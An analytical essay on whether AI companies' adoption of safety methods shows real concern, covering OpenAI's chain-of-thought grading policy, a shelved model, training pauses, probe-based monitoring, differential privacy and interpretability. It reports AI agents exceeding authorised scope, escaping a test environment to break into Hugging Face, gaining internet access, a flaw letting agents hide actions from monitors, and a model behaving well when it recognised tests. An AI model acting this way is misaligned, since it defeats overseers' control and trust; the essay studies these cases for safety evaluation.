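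In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for documenting the safety of training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that automated graders, the programs that score a model's work during training, should not see the model's reasoning. This sacrifices some performance, because a grader that saw the reasoning could reward sound steps and mark down lucky guesses. Outsiders cannot easily estimate how much performance OpenAI loses.

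OpenAI has not always managed to follow this practice. In some training of recent models, graders accidentally saw the models' reasoning. OpenAI disclosed the mistake and presented evidence that it had not damaged monitoring. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, reviewed that evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and mostly agreed. Outsiders would probably not have discovered the mistake, so the disclosure is some evidence that OpenAI takes the practice seriously. The mistake also shows that having a policy does not guarantee that a company routinely follows it.

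### A shelved model and a dropped pledge

OpenAI made a larger and more visible sacrifice in September 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company was holding back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and said its requirements were slowing releases.

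OpenAI adopted safety testing here, and the test results changed an expensive decision. That is much stronger uptake than running tests and publishing the scores. The results were bad for alignment training, since the company's methods had produced a model it was not willing to sell.

Shelving the model also had commercial advantages. Few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI was still dealing with the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose a company that gave safety great weight would have shelved the model 90% of the time, and a company that cared only about its long-term profits 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so someone who thought it 50% likely that OpenAI gives safety great weight should now think it 60% likely.

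The same caution applies to OpenAI's pauses in training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August while it strengthened its research systems. The company paused again in September after a model gained limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The pauses delayed OpenAI's work, but a company that cannot contain its own models also has to protect itself.

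A promise to accept a commercial loss for safety is much weaker evidence than accepting one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of more capable models, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anyone who had counted the pledge as uptake of safety research would have had to stop counting it just when competition made it expensive to keep.

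Anthropic's defenders can argue that a pause by one careful company would only let less careful ones take the lead. If they are right, the old pledge was a mistake, and dropping it doesn't show indifference to safety. But the pledge would still have been poor evidence of what the company would do under pressure.

### Reputation, regulation and liability

A company may accept a cost to avoid a larger one, such as customers lost to a scandal, a regulator's fines or lawsuits from victims. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and each organisation could be a source of bad publicity or legal claims. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices matched new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company says that some of its internal practices go beyond the law, and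 regulation explains those practices least well.

A company can have several motives for accepting help from outside evaluators. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that would examine its models from inside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes that OpenAI presented this as fulfilling commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies. He welcomes the choice of evaluators but says their access falls short of what Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised in September.

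One way to judge a company's motives is to look for cases in which a company that cared about safety would act differently from one that cared only about its reputation and legal position. Good candidates are precautions that outsiders cannot see, that no law requires, or that a company keeps after public attention has moved on. OpenAI's restraint over the chain of thought fits this description better than the shelved model does. A law that compels every developer to use a method that works still makes the public safer, although the method's spread then reflects the law more than the companies' judgement.

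### Is the method strong enough to work?

Adopters can also use a good method in a weak form. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, lets an organisation collect or publish statistics about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about a single member. The strength of this protection is expressed as a number, which makes weak use unusually easy to check for.

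The method adds randomness to the results. A procedure has differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two data sets that differ in one person's record and for any possible result:

probability of the result from one data set ≤ e^ε × its probability from the other

So e^ε is the highest likelihood ratio that an observer can obtain about that person's record, however clever the observer is.

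Suppose a phone reports whether its owner has typed a certain word, giving the true answer 75% of the time and the opposite answer 25% of the time. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone who typed the word as from someone who did not, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. The company can still learn how common the word is. If 20% of owners have typed it, about 35% of phones will answer "yes" (0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 25%), and the company can work back from 35% to 20%.

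The guarantee weakens very quickly as ε grows:

| ε | Highest likelihood ratio (e^ε) | How far an observer's 50% suspicion can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% |
| 8 | about 3,000 | 99.97% |
| 16 | about 8.9 million | 99.99999% |

The last column also shows how often a phone using this scheme would report the true answer. At an ε of 8, it would report a false one about once in 3,000 answers.

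Apple announced in 2016 that it would use differential privacy to learn about its customers' habits, but it did not publish ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked out its value by examining the software on their own computers (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017). Each piece of data had an ε of 1 or 2, which is a meaningful guarantee. But likelihood ratios from separate reports multiply, so their ε values add up. The system allowed a total of up to 16 a day across four uses, including emojis and new words, so the total could reach 480 after 30 days.

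Apple disputed this way of adding up the losses and said it did not link reports to individuals. If nobody can tell which reports came from the same phone, an observer will learn much less than the total suggests. But customers then have to trust Apple not to link their reports, and differential privacy was supposed to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

Later deployments have used widely different values of ε. Apple has since published values between 2 and 8 for particular kinds of report, and it limits the number of reports per day. The US Census Bureau used a total of 19.61 for the 2020 figures that states use to redraw electoral districts, up from 12.2 in a trial version, after users asked for more accurate counts. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained with an ε of at most 2 for each passage of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). By Google's account,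 the model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. That loss of performance helps explain why other adopters chose weaker settings.

Data may stay private even when ε is high, because the guarantee covers the worst case, in which the observer already knows almost everything else, and the added randomness may still defeat ordinary snoopers. But a count of adopters would treat an ε of 2 and an ε of 19.61 as the same success, even though the second gives a much weaker guarantee. It would also have included the Royal Navy's lime juice, which protected poorly against scurvy.

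### Interpretability under the three checks

Interpretability is a useful test case because its uptake has changed quickly. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), Stephen Casper argued that researchers were too easily satisfied with explanations that looked plausible. He wanted them to show that their tools helped engineers with practical tasks, such as finding a fault planted in a model. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planting 12 faults in an image-recognition model and testing 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model's answer. The tools often failed to reveal the faults, even on images that triggered them.

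Google DeepMind's interpretability team later turned towards tests of this kind. It had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, hoping that each feature would correspond to something people can understand. In March 2025 the team reported that these features were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a much simpler tool that raises an alarm when a weighted sum of the model's internal activity is high enough. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and in December it announced a broader shift from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to work that it could test on practical tasks against simple alternatives.

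AI companies now use probes routinely. Google uses them to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. Anthropic's more efficient classifiers use a probe to decide which conversations need a closer look. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* explains that these probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, and other models then examine its reasoning and actions. These deployments are far better evidence of industrial use than Mosbach and colleagues' survey of researchers.

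Probes do well on the check for capability. A probe that flags harmful requests does not make a model better at science or programming, so a company cannot improve the probe just by training a larger model. It is less clear how much credit interpretability research deserves. Researchers were already using linear probes in 2016, and an engineer can train one from labelled examples without understanding how the model works. If the field's central problem is to explain a model's behaviour, companies could probably have built much the same probes without recent progress on that problem.

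A company's use of probes is weak evidence about its motives, because a probe adds only a small calculation to the internal activity the model already computes. A company with a mild interest in avoiding scandal would use one. False alarms and the staff who handle them cost more than the calculation, and a company that paused valuable training runs because of these alarms would give up much more than one that only recorded them.

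The evidence on strength is mixed. Google DeepMind's researchers found that probes trained on short texts often failed on very long ones, and had to develop new designs. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today. In the separate September incident, the system flagged the model's internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

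The September alert is the better evidence, because the replay tested the system on an attack that its designers already knew about. Both results are for the whole system, so they do not show what the probes contributed. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. A monitor that agents can switch off, like differential privacy with a very high ε, can be listed as a safeguard while offering little protection.

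Interpretability has come closer to addressing its central problem in assessments before release. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested, so it might have behaved well for that reason. Researchers located internal patterns associated with recognising a test and suppressed them, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. Ordinary tests of the model's answers could not have isolated the effect of test recognition in this way. But suppressing a pattern may also disturb other things. The model also went on sale anyway, so it is hard to say how much the finding affected the decision to release it.

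Outside assessors have also begun to use these methods. Goodfire, an interpretability company, is one of the four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November 2026. thezvi reports that its researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training. If their findings lead OpenAI to change or stop a training run, that will be stronger evidence of safety value than the agreement.

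A quite different group of adopters works in biology. Protein language models learn patterns in the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, applied sparse autoencoders to one such model, ESM-2, and found up to 2,548 features in a single layer that matched known biological concepts, such as the sites where proteins bind to other molecules. Individual neurons gave at most 46 matches. Some features also pointed to entries missing from a protein database.

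The use of sparse autoencoders on protein models is real uptake by another discipline, and the researchers wanted what interpretability promises, an explanation of what a model has learned. It has no direct bearing on safety, because a better map of binding sites does not make a chatbot more honest or an agent easier to control. It may help indirectly, because biologists can compare a feature with decades of laboratory results, whereas nobody has an independent record of what a language model is "thinking". Success with proteins is therefore modest evidence that sparse autoencoders can find real structure in a model, even though they did worse than a simple probe at detecting harmful requests.
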